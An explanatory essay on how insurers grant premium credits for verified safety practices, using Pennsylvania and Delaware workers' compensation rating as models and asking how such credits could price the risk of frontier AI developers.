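# Insurance Premium Credits for Verified Safety Practices as a Model for Pricing AI Developers' Risk

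## How safety credits change a commercial insurance premium

Businesses buy insurance against injuries to their workers, damage to their buildings and lawsuits from outsiders. Many pay less because someone has reviewed their operations and found them safer than usual. Insurers call a percentage taken off the premium a credit and a percentage added to it a debit. Could an insurer also charge frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, less if their safety practices pass an audit?

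The insurer could also be a government. Under an indemnity scheme, the state promises to pay for damage too large for developers or private insurers to cover, and can charge a fee for doing so. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making such a scheme compulsory for developers of the largest models, with fees based on estimated risk. Whether the insurer is public or private, someone has to decide which safety practices earn a credit, what percentage each is worth and who checks them. Workers' compensation insurers already do this for factories and building sites, using rules set out in public rating manuals.

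### From payroll to premium

Workers' compensation pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages of employees hurt on the job. Pricing starts with the class of business. Roofers get hurt more often than clerks, so each class has its own rate per $100 of payroll. Payroll is the exposure, the measure of how much there is to insure. Multiplying the rate by the exposure gives the manual premium, the price before any adjustment for the individual employer. SWIF, Pennsylvania's state-run workers' compensation insurer, gives applicants the same formula, annual payroll divided by 100 and multiplied by the class rate.

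In Pennsylvania, the Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau (PCRB), a non-governmental body that the insurers maintain, pools all its members' claims and uses them to calculate the part of the rate that goes to paying losses. PCRB's *Rule VI* calls these amounts loss costs and expresses them in dollars per unit of exposure. The state's Insurance Commissioner approves the loss costs, and each insurer then applies its own multiplier to cover expenses and profit.

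Next comes experience rating, which adjusts the premium according to the employer's own past claims. The bureau compares the employer's losses over several years with what an average employer of that class and size would have had. A small firm's record is mostly luck, so the bureau gives it only partial weight. Actuaries call the weight credibility, written C, and it runs from 0 (ignore the record) to 1 (trust it fully). In simplified form:

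experience modification = C × (actual losses ÷ expected losses) + (1 − C)

An employer with a credibility of 0.5 and losses at 80% of the expected level gets a modification of 0.90, which lowers its premium by 10%. The smallest employers get no modification. The Pennsylvania Department of Labor and Industry's *About Underwriting/Guide to Applicants* puts the threshold at $10,000 of premium over the experience period, calculated at the bureau's loss costs.

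Two further adjustments depend on what the employer does, whatever its claims have been. Schedule rating moves the premium up or down, within a limit that the insurer has filed with the regulator, for listed features of the business that the standard rate does not reflect. A loss-control credit is a reduction, often of fixed size, for adopting a particular safety programme or device that someone has verified. Put together:

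premium = manual premium × experience modification × (1 ± schedule adjustment) × (1 − loss-control credit)

A hypothetical Pennsylvania employer has a payroll of $2.5 million. For April 2026, PCRB proposed a loss cost of $2.853 per $100 of payroll for class 0007, so an insurer with a multiplier of 1.40 would charge about $4.00. The employer has the 0.90 modification calculated above, a 10% schedule credit for its safety equipment and programme, and Pennsylvania's 5% credit for a certified safety committee.

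| Step | Calculation | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
| Manual premium | $2,500,000 ÷ 100 × $4.00 | $100,000 |
| Experience modification | × 0.90 | $90,000 |
| Schedule credit of 10% | × 0.90 | $81,000 |
| Safety committee credit of 5% | × 0.95 | $76,950 |

The three reductions come to 23.05%, slightly less than their sum, because each one applies to a premium that the others have already lowered. The safety committee therefore saves this employer $4,050 rather than $5,000. The credits do not apply to a few charges. For example, SWIF adds 12.9 cents per $100 of payroll for terrorism and other catastrophes, which would be another $3,225 here no matter how safe the workplace is.

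Of the saving, $13,050 comes from credits for the employer's current practices and $10,000 from its claims record. Those practices may have helped improve the record, but the insurer would have given the $10,000 credit without knowing about them.

### What the Pennsylvania schedule lists

PCRB's *Schedule Rating Plan* names nine characteristics and gives a range for each. An insurer may use the plan for an employer of any size or not use it at all.

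| Characteristic | Credit or debit allowed |
|---|---|
| Workplace maintenance or operation | up to 10% |
| Risk elements the classification does not address | up to 10% |
| Medical facilities in or near the workplace | up to 5% |
| Safety equipment and devices, present or missing | up to 5% |
| Extraordinary safety programmes | up to 5% |
| Qualifications of employees | up to 10% |
| Management's cooperation with the insurer | up to 5% |
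| Considerations related to policy expenses | up to 5% |
| Other characteristics, to be specified | up to 10% |
| **Whole schedule** | **up to 25%** |

The maximum credits for the nine entries add up to 65%, well over the 25% cap. An underwriter can therefore grant the full 25% without crediting any safety equipment or safety programme, for instance through maintenance, staff qualifications and helpful management. The entries for safety equipment and safety programmes can contribute at most 10 points between them. Another entry covers the insurer's own expenses, which have nothing to do with injuries, and the last covers anything the underwriter chooses to specify.

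For the employer in the example, the schedule could lower the $90,000 to $67,500 or raise it to $112,500, based on characteristics that "in the sole judgment" of the insurer are not adequately reflected in the employer's past experience. This condition guards against double counting. If good housekeeping has already lowered a firm's claims, and so its modification, the firm should not receive a second credit for it.

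In practice, schedule rating and experience rating overlap. California's state-run insurer, the State Compensation Insurance Fund, publishes the items it considers in schedule rating. Under safety practices, it lists the employer's actual frequency of lost-wage claims compared with the frequency expected for its class and payroll. Experience rating uses much the same information. Other items on the list are closer to what an audit of an AI developer might cover: management's commitment to safety, the identification and control of hazards, training and supervision, and compliance with safety standards. The fund says its assessment may include a visit from its loss-control staff.

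### Rules that restrain the underwriter

With that much discretion, an insurer could easily use a schedule credit as a discount to win the account. State rules are meant to prevent this, mainly by requiring paperwork.

In Pennsylvania, a credit or debit can take effect only after the insurer receives the information that supports it. The insurer must keep that information on file while the policy remains open to audit, and produce it if the employer, the bureau or the state insurance department asks. It cannot change the adjustment during the policy unless the employer agrees. North Carolina also calls for documented evidence, and its rules provide for removing a debit once the employer has corrected the cause. This gives the employer more reason to fix the problem promptly than if the debit lasted until renewal.

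The Washington Administrative Code's *Schedule rating plan rules* cover commercial property, general liability, commercial motor insurance and several other lines, but not workers' compensation. They limit the premium adjustment to 25% in either direction, and an insurer may not exceed that limit by combining the schedule with other rating plans. The plan must provide for an objective analysis of the risk and base the decision on specific information. If an insurer rates a customer below average, it must disclose the factors responsible on request, so that the customer can correct them.

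Washington also requires insurers to document cases in which the analysis led to no credit or debit. Without these records, an examiner would see only the customers whose premiums changed and could not tell whether the insurer treated similar customers alike.

These rules make a credit traceable but do much less to ensure that it is correct. The Pennsylvania plan does not require the insurer to visit the workplace, or to show that employers with a 5% credit for safety equipment go on to have 5% fewer losses. The underwriter who grants the credit also checks the evidence for it, and works for a company that wants the business.

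### Fixed credits that someone else certifies

Pennsylvania law, not the insurer, sets the percentage for the state's safety committee credit. FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 77 P.S. Workers' Compensation § 1038.2* describes a 5% discount at the first renewal after the state certifies the committee, and again each year if the employer verifies on a state form that the committee still operates and meets the requirements. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Schedule W Instructions* have insurers report the credit on a separate line so the state can see what it costs.

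The requirements concern procedure. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Labor and Industry's *State-Certified Workplace Safety Committee Program*, a committee needs at least two representatives of the employer and two of the employees, and it must have met monthly for six full months before it qualifies. Qualified trainers must have taught its members subjects including hazard inspection and accident investigation, and it must keep agendas, attendance lists and minutes. An official can confirm all of this from documents, and the discount is the same whether or not the committee ever gets a dangerous machine repaired.

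Delaware's voluntary Workplace Safety Program, which dates from 1989, uses inspections to verify employers' safety practices. Under the Delaware Department of Insurance's *Delaware Workplace Safety Regulation*, an employer fills in a questionnaire about its safety programme, training, efforts to find hazards and injuries over the past three years. An independent safety company under contract to the department then inspects each work location twice, once by appointment and once unannounced, and every location must pass both inspections. In later years, one unannounced inspection is enough. The employer pays at least $150 per location for each inspection, but the state picks the inspector. An employer that fails can ask to be inspected again.

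Since 2013, the legislature has allowed insurers to substitute their own inspections if the department certifies that their procedures are at least as rigorous. The Delaware Department of Insurance issued *Domestic/Foreign Insurers Bulletin No. 64* (2026) in July because some insurers had failed to get their procedures recertified. The bulletin states that recertification is due twice a year, calls for inspectors' qualifications, and requires each report to explain in detail how the evidence did or did not affect the employer's eligibility.

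The size of the Delaware credit comes from a formula, which for years was

credit = 20% × (1 − C)

where C is the employer's credibility in experience rating. The better an employer's claims record can speak for it, the less the inspection is worth. An employer with full credibility gets nothing, since its modification should already reflect its safety. One too small or too new to have a modification counted as having a credibility of 0.05, which gave it 19%.

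One drawback of linking the safety credit to experience rating is that a change to the rating plan can also change the credit. When Delaware changed its experience rating plan in December 2024, the maximum safety credit fell. Citizen Portal's *Committee unanimously releases bill to restore maximum workplace safety credit to 12%* (2026), an automated summary of a legislative hearing, reports the insurance department's explanation that the reduction was unintentional. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 19 of the Delaware Code* (2026) doubled the multiplier to 40% for credits that the department communicates from 1 December 2026. Pencek (2026), in *Delaware workers' comp rates drop again*, gives the new maximum as 12%, which implies that the lowest credibility among eligible employers is now about 0.70. An employer with that credibility would have received 6% under the old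 multiplier. The legislature chose the maximum it wanted and adjusted the formula to produce it, without any finding that workplaces had become safer.

### Who pays for the credits

If an insurer gives credits and changes nothing else, it collects less premium to cover the same claims, unless the credits also reduce claims. Delaware deals with this by building a factor for the programme into the loss costs that every insurer starts from. Under the regulation, the programme is meant to leave the total premium of eligible employers unchanged. Such a plan is premium-neutral because it funds the credits for some employers through slightly higher rates for all.

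The *2024 Delaware Workplace Safety Program Analysis of Experience* (2024), from DCRB, Delaware's counterpart of the Pennsylvania bureau, found that participants accounted for 24% of premium on average between 2006 and 2021 and received an average credit of 12%. These credits cost 2.9% of total premium, so base rates have to rise by about 3% to recover the money. An employer outside the programme then pays 3% more than it would if the programme did not exist, and a participant with the average credit pays 9.4% less. The Delaware Department of Insurance's *Workplace Safety Program* page states that there are no penalties for failing to qualify. An employer that tries and fails is charged nothing extra for failing, but like every employer outside the programme, it already pays the higher base rate that funds the credits.

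The offset would be fair if participants had fewer losses, but the bureau's own analysis found that they had more. Their later claims would have justified a 20% debit.

Delaware's regulation also covers employers that have both kinds of credit. An insurer may reduce a schedule credit it gave for safety reasons, to avoid crediting the same practices twice, but it may not withdraw one it gave for "competitive" reasons. This distinction implies that some schedule credits have nothing to do with risk.

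Employers save modest sums. According to the committee record in the Citizen Portal summary, about 932 businesses participate and together save roughly $4.9 million a year, or about $5,300 each on average. That easily covers a few inspection fees but would not pay for rebuilding a production line.

### Buildings

Commercial property insurers price a building on four things, which underwriters remember as COPE. Construction is what the building is made of: timber burns, and reinforced concrete mostly does not. Occupancy is what people do inside it, so a restaurant with deep fryers costs more to insure than an office in an identical shell. Protection covers the public fire service and water supply as well as the owner's own alarms and sprinklers. Exposure, the last of the four, means hazards from outside, such as a paint warehouse next door or dry brush up to the wall. (It is a different use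 of the word from exposure as the quantity insured, which for property is the value of the building and its contents.)

These features affect the price at two points, first in the rate itself and then through schedule rating. For a large or unusual building, a surveyor may inspect the site and calculate a rate for that building alone, while smaller buildings get a class rate based on their type of construction and use. Schedule rating then adjusts the premium for features the rate left out. The Washington rules allow an insurer to consider construction and maintenance, the suitability of the occupancy, the location, and the quality of fire and police protection, as well as less tangible factors such as employee training, safety programming and management's capacity for loss control. At a hypothetical rate of 30 cents per $100, a $5 million building has a manual premium of $15,000, and Washington's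 limit would let an insurer use schedule rating to raise or lower that by up to $3,750.

Verification is easier in property insurance than in workers' compensation. The insurer's engineer can see what the walls are made of, measure the distance to the next building and test the water pressure, and most of this will be the same next year. Sprinklers and storm-resistant roofs can earn their own credits for the same reason. But somebody can shut a sprinkler valve the day after the inspection, and how carefully a business runs its kitchen is no easier to observe than how carefully it runs a factory floor. Much of an AI developer's safety work also depends on day-to-day conduct that is hard to observe.

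### A government that charges for risk

The usual model for state indemnity of AI developers is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law under which private insurers and the government have shared liability for nuclear accidents since 1957. It is seriously flawed as a model for pricing because, as Trout points out, the government set each nuclear plant's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum power output by fixed multipliers. In terms of the premium formula, operators paid only the manual premium, a rate times an exposure, with no modification, schedule adjustment or credit. A careful operator therefore paid the same as a careless one with a plant of equal size, and could lower the fee only by designing a smaller plant.

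Trout proposes surveying experts, including developers, on the likelihood of various disasters, rather than using a schedule of audited practices. He thinks a government agency would find it costly to estimate risks and would struggle to learn what well-resourced developers know about their own systems. Respondents would be paid by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, honesty is then each respondent's best strategy, as long as they expect most others to be honest. Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so the agency could exclude a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

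Developers would pay the fee for each training run, and its size would depend on effective compute, which is the computation used in training adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. This brings back part of the nuclear problem. One of Trout's sample questions is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained on a given amount of compute, and the answer is the same for two developers who train at that scale with very different safeguards. The fees could reflect that difference only if the survey covered each developer separately and the respondents knew what each one did. An audit is the obvious source of that knowledge, so the survey and the inspection look less like rivals than Trout suggests.

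Other proposals leave more room for conditions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) has private insurers cover the first layers of loss and the government cover the excess. The government could demand security measures, transparency and premium contributions in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which no private evaluator could produce. Insurers would use these scores to set premiums, as they do with the verdict of Delaware's inspector. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors a dedicated insurer for frontier developers, possibly one they own jointly, which could borrow engineers from its members as the nuclear industry does. Its premiums would be high, but the major developers could afford them.

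All of these schemes lack the kind of claims data used to set workers' compensation rates. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal scheme modeled on Price-Anderson. But the proposal depends on a national database of AI incidents, because all pricing requires figures on how often losses happen and how large they are. Until such figures exist, a developer's record of catastrophic losses has almost no actuarial credibility. Delaware's formula would give that developer nearly the largest credit available, based entirely on the inspector's findings.

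## The theory of when a premium credit reduces losses

Firms with a safety credit may have fewer losses than other firms for three reasons. Firms that were already safer may be the ones that obtain the credit (selection). The prospect of the credit may lead firms to adopt safer practices (incentives). An inspector checking whether a firm qualifies may also point out a hazard, such as a frayed cable, that the firm then fixes regardless of the effect on its premium (advice). Incentives and advice reduce total losses, while selection only changes how firms share the cost of those losses.

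Comparing the losses of credited and uncredited firms cannot show whether a credit prevented any injuries. Suppose a class of business has ten firms. Four have guards on their machines and average $50,000 a year in injury losses, while the other six average $70,000, so the class loses $620,000 a year. If an insurer gives the four a credit and no firm changes its practices, the credited firms' losses are 29% lower than the others', but the class still loses $620,000. Now suppose the credit persuades two more firms to fit guards, and their losses fall to $50,000 each. The class's total drops to $580,000, but the gap between credited and uncredited firms is still 29%.

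Selection and incentives can also operate together. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study of American motorists who could let their insurer monitor their driving for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted then became 30% safer.

An insurer's safety advice may reduce losses even without a discount, so it should be considered separately from the credit. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* identifies seven ways that liability insurers regulate their customers, and it lists risk-based pricing and loss-prevention services separately. If most of the reduction in losses comes from the inspector's suggestions, the credit mainly pays customers to allow the inspection, and a smaller credit might be enough.

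### What a credit has to be worth

Let P be the premium before the credit and r the credit rate. The practice costs the firm k a year and saves it s a year in losses that insurance does not cover, such as downtime and retraining. The firm adopts the practice for the credit when

r × P + s > k

If s alone exceeds k, the firm already has reason enough to adopt, and a credit merely rewards it for doing so.

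The insurer looks at the fall in expected insured losses, ΔL. It at least breaks even when

r ≤ ΔL ÷ P

A practice that cuts insured losses by 10% usually justifies a credit of less than 10%, because part of the premium pays for the insurer's expenses and profit. At an expected loss ratio of 70%, it justifies a credit of at most 7%. Inspection costs lower that limit, and savings on commissions and premium taxes raise it slightly.

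A credit can satisfy both conditions only if k is less than s + ΔL, meaning that the practice must cost less than it saves the firm and the insurer together. The hypothetical employer below pays a premium of $100,000 and has expected insured losses of $70,000.

| | Machine guards | Rebuilt production line |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in expected insured losses | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Largest credit the insurer can justify | 7% | 7% |
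| Firm's own uninsured savings | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Yearly cost of the practice | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| Credit needed to change behaviour | more than 5% | more than 11% |

A 6% credit for the guards benefits both the firm and the insurer before inspection costs. The firm receives $6,000, saves another $4,000 and spends $9,000, which leaves it $1,000 better off. The insurer gives up $6,000 to avoid $7,000 in losses. Their combined gain is only $2,000, so the arrangement fails if inspection costs more than that. Delaware's minimum fee of $150 per location is well below this limit, but several days of a specialist engineer's time would exceed it.

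A 7% credit for rebuilding the production line is actuarially fair, but it wouldn't persuade a firm to rebuild, since the firm would spend $15,000 to gain $11,000. Only firms that had rebuilt their lines for other reasons would claim it. An insurer that offered more than 11% to persuade the rest would lose over $4,000 a year on each.

The yearly cost also doesn't show whether the firm trusts the credit to last. If the guards cost $45,000 and last five years, the firm has to believe that the credit will last five years too. Employers in Delaware may doubt that after the cut in the state's maximum credit.

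### Insurers as private regulators

Legal scholars dispute whether credits like these can substitute for some government regulation. In *Outsourcing regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) make the best-known case that credits can. They argue that insurers have better information about risk than most agencies and lose money when they misjudge it. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss prevented. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can also require it, lower its premiums and take business from its rivals.

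*How insurance substitutes regulation*, a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, compares premiums that vary with risk to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. A regulator must decide whether every factory needs a given device, while an insurer only has to price the reduction in risk. Each factory then buys the device if its own costs are low enough, which is the adoption condition with k differing from firm to firm.

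Ben-Shahar and Logue also argue that insurers can take account of benefits the customer would ignore. A hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. The owner gains nothing from this wider deterrence, but a company insuring many cars does, and discounts for such devices have often reached 20%. They concede that insurers' incentives will sometimes differ from society's. They also cite evidence that workers' compensation has made workplaces safer, but that evidence concerns experience rating, so it is of little use in judging credits for inspected practices.

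The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of these devices only limit harm that insurance itself has caused. For example, without insurance the firm would bear all its injury losses, so the $9,000 machine guards would save it $11,000 and it would install them without being prompted. Insurance removes $7,000 of that saving, which creates moral hazard, and the credit restores $6,000. Workers are no safer than if the firm had never bought a policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that Abraham and Schwarcz treat deductibles the same way, as a part of the loss that nobody has insured.

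Whether a policy with credits reduces losses depends on what it replaces. States require employers to insure against workplace injuries, so an employer without such a policy would realistically have one without credits, and a credit that leads it to install guards does prevent injuries. AI developers' existing policies, according to Trout, almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and cap what the insurer pays on any one claim. Developers are therefore largely uninsured against catastrophes, and new cover could make them less careful than they are now.

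### When insurance can reduce harm

Trout's December 2025 article tries to settle the dispute by asking when people are safer with insurance than without it. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, so he has a professional interest in the answer. Two non-profits, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, supported the research, and he states that his employer did not fund it.

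He first looks for reasons why firms take too little care even when uninsured. If there are none, insurance can only make matters worse or leave them unchanged. If there are some, he then asks whether insurers, by correcting them, are likely to increase care more than moral hazard reduces it.

At the first step, Trout separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers can stop buying from a firm that makes dangerous products, but people living near a chemical plant can't punish its owner that way. He finds the most room for improvement in rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders, and thinks frontier AI developers have reasons to neglect these. Rivals can copy safety research that one company pays for. Developers race for market share, and one company's disaster would damage the reputation of all. Founders of young technology companies also tend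 to be overconfident.

Whether insurers would correct any of this depends on the kind of customer, risk, insurer and market. Insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. He finds that specialist insurers are better at preventing losses, especially mutuals, which their policyholders own. The evidence on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution has sometimes been associated with more harm, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

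He therefore recommends that governments require only the leading developers to carry insurance, each with limits of about $2 billion or more, against named catastrophes that the policy may not exclude. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent, because no outsider would then judge the risk. He predicts that a broader mandate with limits near $100 million would achieve little.

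Trout's framework is useful for predicting where insurance might help, but it relies mainly on theory and does not estimate by how much. He also concedes that insurers will struggle to price one AI company's technological risk against another's, which is a problem for safety credits. Premiums may instead depend on the scale of a developer's operations and the sectors that use its products. Such premiums could discourage developers from deploying too much too quickly, but like the nuclear indemnity fees, they would not reward care.

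Trout answers that an insurer can make a practice a condition of cover. This could also work for the production line in the table, where no fair credit would. Where insurance is compulsory, a firm that refuses the condition loses its right to operate, which is worth far more than a few per cent of premium. But the threat works only if the firm cannot find a more lenient insurer.

### Rival insurers

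Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to push insurers towards better safety pricing, but it can also remove a firm's incentive to adopt a safety practice. A credit is worth only the difference between the price a firm pays with it and the best price it can get without the practice. If a rival offers the employer in the table 5% off without requiring machine guards, the 6% credit for installing them is worth only 1%, or $1,000. Adding the firm's own savings brings the total benefit to $5,000, which is less than the $9,000 cost. Trout notes that insurers tend to underprice when they are competing for market share, and that a new line of business such as AI gives them an extra reason to do so, because early customers supply claims data.

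Regulators can also hold premiums too low. *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers' Compensation Insurance* examined 24 American states from 1984 to 1990, when officials often refused or reduced the increases insurers requested. Holding premiums below the level of risk was associated with faster growth in losses.

Competition also discourages insurers from paying for prevention themselves. *Dynamic Prevention in Short Term Insurance Contracts* models an insurer that can make a permanent safety improvement for a customer who can then leave. Once the insurer has paid, the customer can demand a lower price or take the reduced risk to a competitor, so the insurer delays the investment. This problem fully applies to inspections and advice provided by the insurer, but less to credits, because the firm pays for the safety practice and the insurer rewards it year by year.

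Too little competition can also keep insurers from rewarding precautions. Actuarial Post's *Do insurers adjust prices for adoption of loss prevention* summarises a study of municipalities that found only limited evidence of lower prices for those that had invested in loss-prevention technology. One explanation it offers is that insurers faced too few rivals to have to pass the savings on. The single specialist insurer that Trout favours could have the same weakness if investors owned it. A mutual would return the savings to the developers, though not necessarily to the ones whose precautions produced them.

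*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that insurers have reasons to cooperate in keeping risks high, since danger creates demand for insurance. Car insurance is a counterexample, because American insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

### Fewer lawsuits or less harm

For a liability insurer, the insured losses in the break-even condition are the claims it has to pay. A practice that makes lawsuits harder to win can therefore earn a fair credit even if just as many people are hurt. For example, an AI developer's incident log can help engineers prevent the next failure, but it can also give plaintiffs' lawyers evidence of negligence in the last one. An insurer concerned only with claims might prefer that the developer keep no log, and critics of cyber insurance say that insurers' lawyers have already encouraged this kind of secrecy.

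Making customers bear part of each loss does not fully solve this. *Liability and liability insurance*, an article on medical malpractice, observes that doctors usually have almost complete cover, although standard theory predicts that they would share the cost of claims. Sharing the cost would help prevent injuries, but it would also leave the insurer with less at stake in court, and so with less reason to mount the strong legal defence that doctors also want from their policies.

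Trout favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The insurer then saves little by disputing fault and gains more by preventing harm. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a firm with industry practice, so a monopoly insurer could profit from keeping industry standards low. Workers' compensation largely avoids this problem because it pays injured employees regardless of fault.

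### Losses too large to pay

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Such a firm has little reason to buy full insurance, as Shavell showed in *The judgment proof problem* (1986). If it has $30,000 and could face a $100,000 judgment, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses it would never have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that this tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers cannot.

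Trout tests whether AI companies could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that he thinks private insurers could cover for one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, and that most of the startups probably could not. His startup figures are from 2025 and are already out of date for the largest startups. The test also doesn't cover liabilities above $20 billion, and a company that could pay that much might still be unable to pay for a much larger disaster.

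Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an expected $250 million of harm a year. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so the precaution is worth just $25 million a year to it. (Its owners would also lose future profits, though Trout notes that a company more afraid of commercial failure than of lawsuits may cut safety spending further.) A private insurer covering $20 billion would save an expected $10 million a year in claims, so it could justify a credit of at most that amount. Together these come to $35 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer does not adopt it.

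If the developer took the precaution, a government that had agreed to pay the remaining $430 billion would save an expected $215 million a year. The government's fee would need to be at least $430 million a year to cover the risk, and a 16% credit, about $69 million, would be enough to persuade the developer to take the precaution. After giving the credit, the government would still save an expected $146 million or so a year, provided that it actually charged such a fee and could tell whether the developer had taken the precaution.

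## Insurers' rating records: credits given and credits justified

An insurer gives a schedule credit when it expects a firm's losses to be lower than its premium would otherwise imply. A rating bureau can later check that forecast against the firm's claims. PCRB's *Schedule Rating 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026) does this for Pennsylvania workers' compensation policies from 2006 to 2022. Insurers applied schedule rating to about 60% of eligible premium, and the average credit was 24%. The credited firms' later losses would have justified a credit of about 1%, which PCRB calls the indicated credit. Debits were much more accurate, generally between 20% and 25%, which was close to the indicated level.

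### Calculating the indicated credit

PCRB starts from what it calls standard premium, which is payroll times the bureau's loss costs times the employer's experience modification. This excludes the schedule adjustment and the insurer's own multiplier for expenses and profit. PCRB then calculates the premium that would have given the credited firms the same loss ratio as firms with no schedule adjustment. The indicated credit is the difference between that premium and the standard premium, as a percentage of the standard premium.

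Suppose the credited firms have a standard premium of $100, and the unadjusted firms have losses of 50 cents per dollar of premium. An indicated credit of 1% means that a premium of $99 would have given both groups the same loss ratio, so the credited firms' losses must be $49.50. After a 24% credit, however, they paid only $76. Their loss ratio is therefore 49.50 ÷ 76, or 0.65, about 1.30 times that of the unadjusted firms. The 50 cents makes no difference to the result, because in general

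relative loss ratio = (1 − indicated credit) ÷ (1 − actual credit) = 0.99 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.30

The previous edition, PCRB's *Schedule Rating Analysis of Experience 2024* (2024), gives these totals for 2006 to 2021:

| | Credited firms | Debited firms | Unadjusted firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 932,394 | 361,160 | 2,715,116 |
| Standard premium | $23.01 billion | $4.54 billion | $18.18 billion |
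| Premium after credits and debits | $17.44 billion | $5.50 billion | $18.18 billion |
| Losses | $11.39 billion | $2.83 billion | $9.08 billion |
| Loss ratio | 0.653 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Adjustment given | 24.2% credit | 21.1% debit | none |
| Adjustment indicated | 0.8% credit | 24.5% debit | none |

Insurers gave $5.57 billion in credits, and by this calculation the credited firms' losses justified $188 million of that. Credits exceeded debits by $4.6 billion, so schedule rating was far from premium-neutral and reduced the total standard premium by 10%.

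The 16-year average obscures a steep decline in the indicated credit. It rose from 8.8% in 2006 to 17.2% in 2012, but from 2014 onwards the credited firms' losses indicated a debit every year. Insurers meanwhile gave slightly larger credits. In 2021 they gave an average credit of 26.7% to firms whose losses indicated a 7.3% debit, and those firms' loss ratio was 46% higher than that of the unadjusted firms.

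The average of 26.7% can exceed the 25% limit in PCRB's own plan because the figures include plans that insurers filed themselves. With an average this high, many credited firms seem to have received close to the most their insurer could give. A credit that nearly every recipient gets in full does little to distinguish a very safe firm from a fairly safe one.

### How the comparison group differs

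The unadjusted firms are much smaller, with an average standard premium of $6,698 compared with $24,674 for credited firms. If PCRB's loss costs fit large employers better or worse than small ones, the error would appear in this calculation as a credit or debit unrelated to safety. Insurers also extended schedule rating to smaller employers over time, and the credited firms' average premium fell from $44,980 in 2006 to $16,092 in 2021. Some of the decline in the indicated credit may therefore reflect a change in which firms received credits, rather than worse judgment by insurers.

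The two groups' claims also differed in number and size. Per $1 million of standard premium, credited firms had about 62 claims averaging $7,925, and unadjusted firms had about 52 averaging $9,536, so the total cost was nearly the same. Credited firms also had about 10% more claims involving lost wages, so their claims weren't all for minor injuries. These rates are per dollar of premium rather than per worker, so they do not show that a worker at a credited firm was more likely to be hurt.

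Firms with an indicated credit of 1% may have been more than 1% safer than average, because standard premium already includes the experience modification. For example, a firm whose losses are 20% below its class average and whose modification is 0.80 has an indicated schedule credit of zero. PCRB's calculation measures only what the underwriter's judgment added to the claims record, which is the right test for a schedule credit.

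PCRB's test counts only losses, so lower expenses could justify part of the 24%. An insurer's fixed costs of issuing and servicing a policy take up a smaller share of a large premium than of a small one, and the Pennsylvania schedule allows a credit of up to 5% for expenses. But even if every credited firm deserved the full 5%, most of the average credit would remain unexplained.

The price a firm pays also depends on the insurer's multiplier. An insurer with a multiplier of 1.40 that gives a 24% credit charges the same as a rival with a multiplier of 1.064 that gives none. If insurers set their multipliers high because they expect to give credits, the credited price may be the normal price, and firms without a credit pay extra. PCRB's data cannot be used to check whether this happens because the data exclude the multipliers.

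### The right firms but the wrong amounts

PCRB interprets its results more favourably, concluding that insurers have largely identified which firms deserve credits and which deserve debits, but have overestimated the credits. It values the flexibility that schedule rating gives insurers, but urges them to make their adjustments more precise.

The yearly figures partly support this. Credited firms had lower losses per dollar of standard premium than debited firms in each of the 16 years, and 20% lower losses over the whole period. Underwriters evidently know something that the class rate and the claims record don't capture. But after credits and debits, credited firms paid 37% less per dollar of standard premium than debited firms, so the price gap was nearly twice the loss gap.

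The average credit of 24% is still too large with a different comparison group. The credited firms' losses would justify a credit of about 3% when measured against all employers, and 20% even when measured against only the debited firms, the group that insurers themselves considered the worst.

Competition could explain why insurers judge debits more accurately than credits. An employer that receives an undeserved debit can look for another insurer, so a debit tends to last only if other insurers also see a bad risk. Competition doesn't correct undeserved credits in this way, because employers have no reason to turn them down. But debits are less accurate than the averages suggest. The indicated debit was 13% in 2012 and 49% in 2007, while the average debit insurers actually applied stayed between 16% and 25%.

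None of this shows whether credits changed what firms did. Suppose that without credits, the credited firms would have had losses 20% higher than other firms, but the prospect of a credit led them to improve until their losses matched those of other firms. The indicated credit would be zero, even though the credits had prevented a sixth of the credited firms' losses. To detect such an effect, researchers need to know what happened to injuries when the incentive changed.

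PCRB's published totals also combine all the reasons for a credit. They do not show whether firms credited for safety equipment did better than firms credited for cooperative management, so an insurer cannot use them to decide which entries to keep.

### Credits that underwriters do not control

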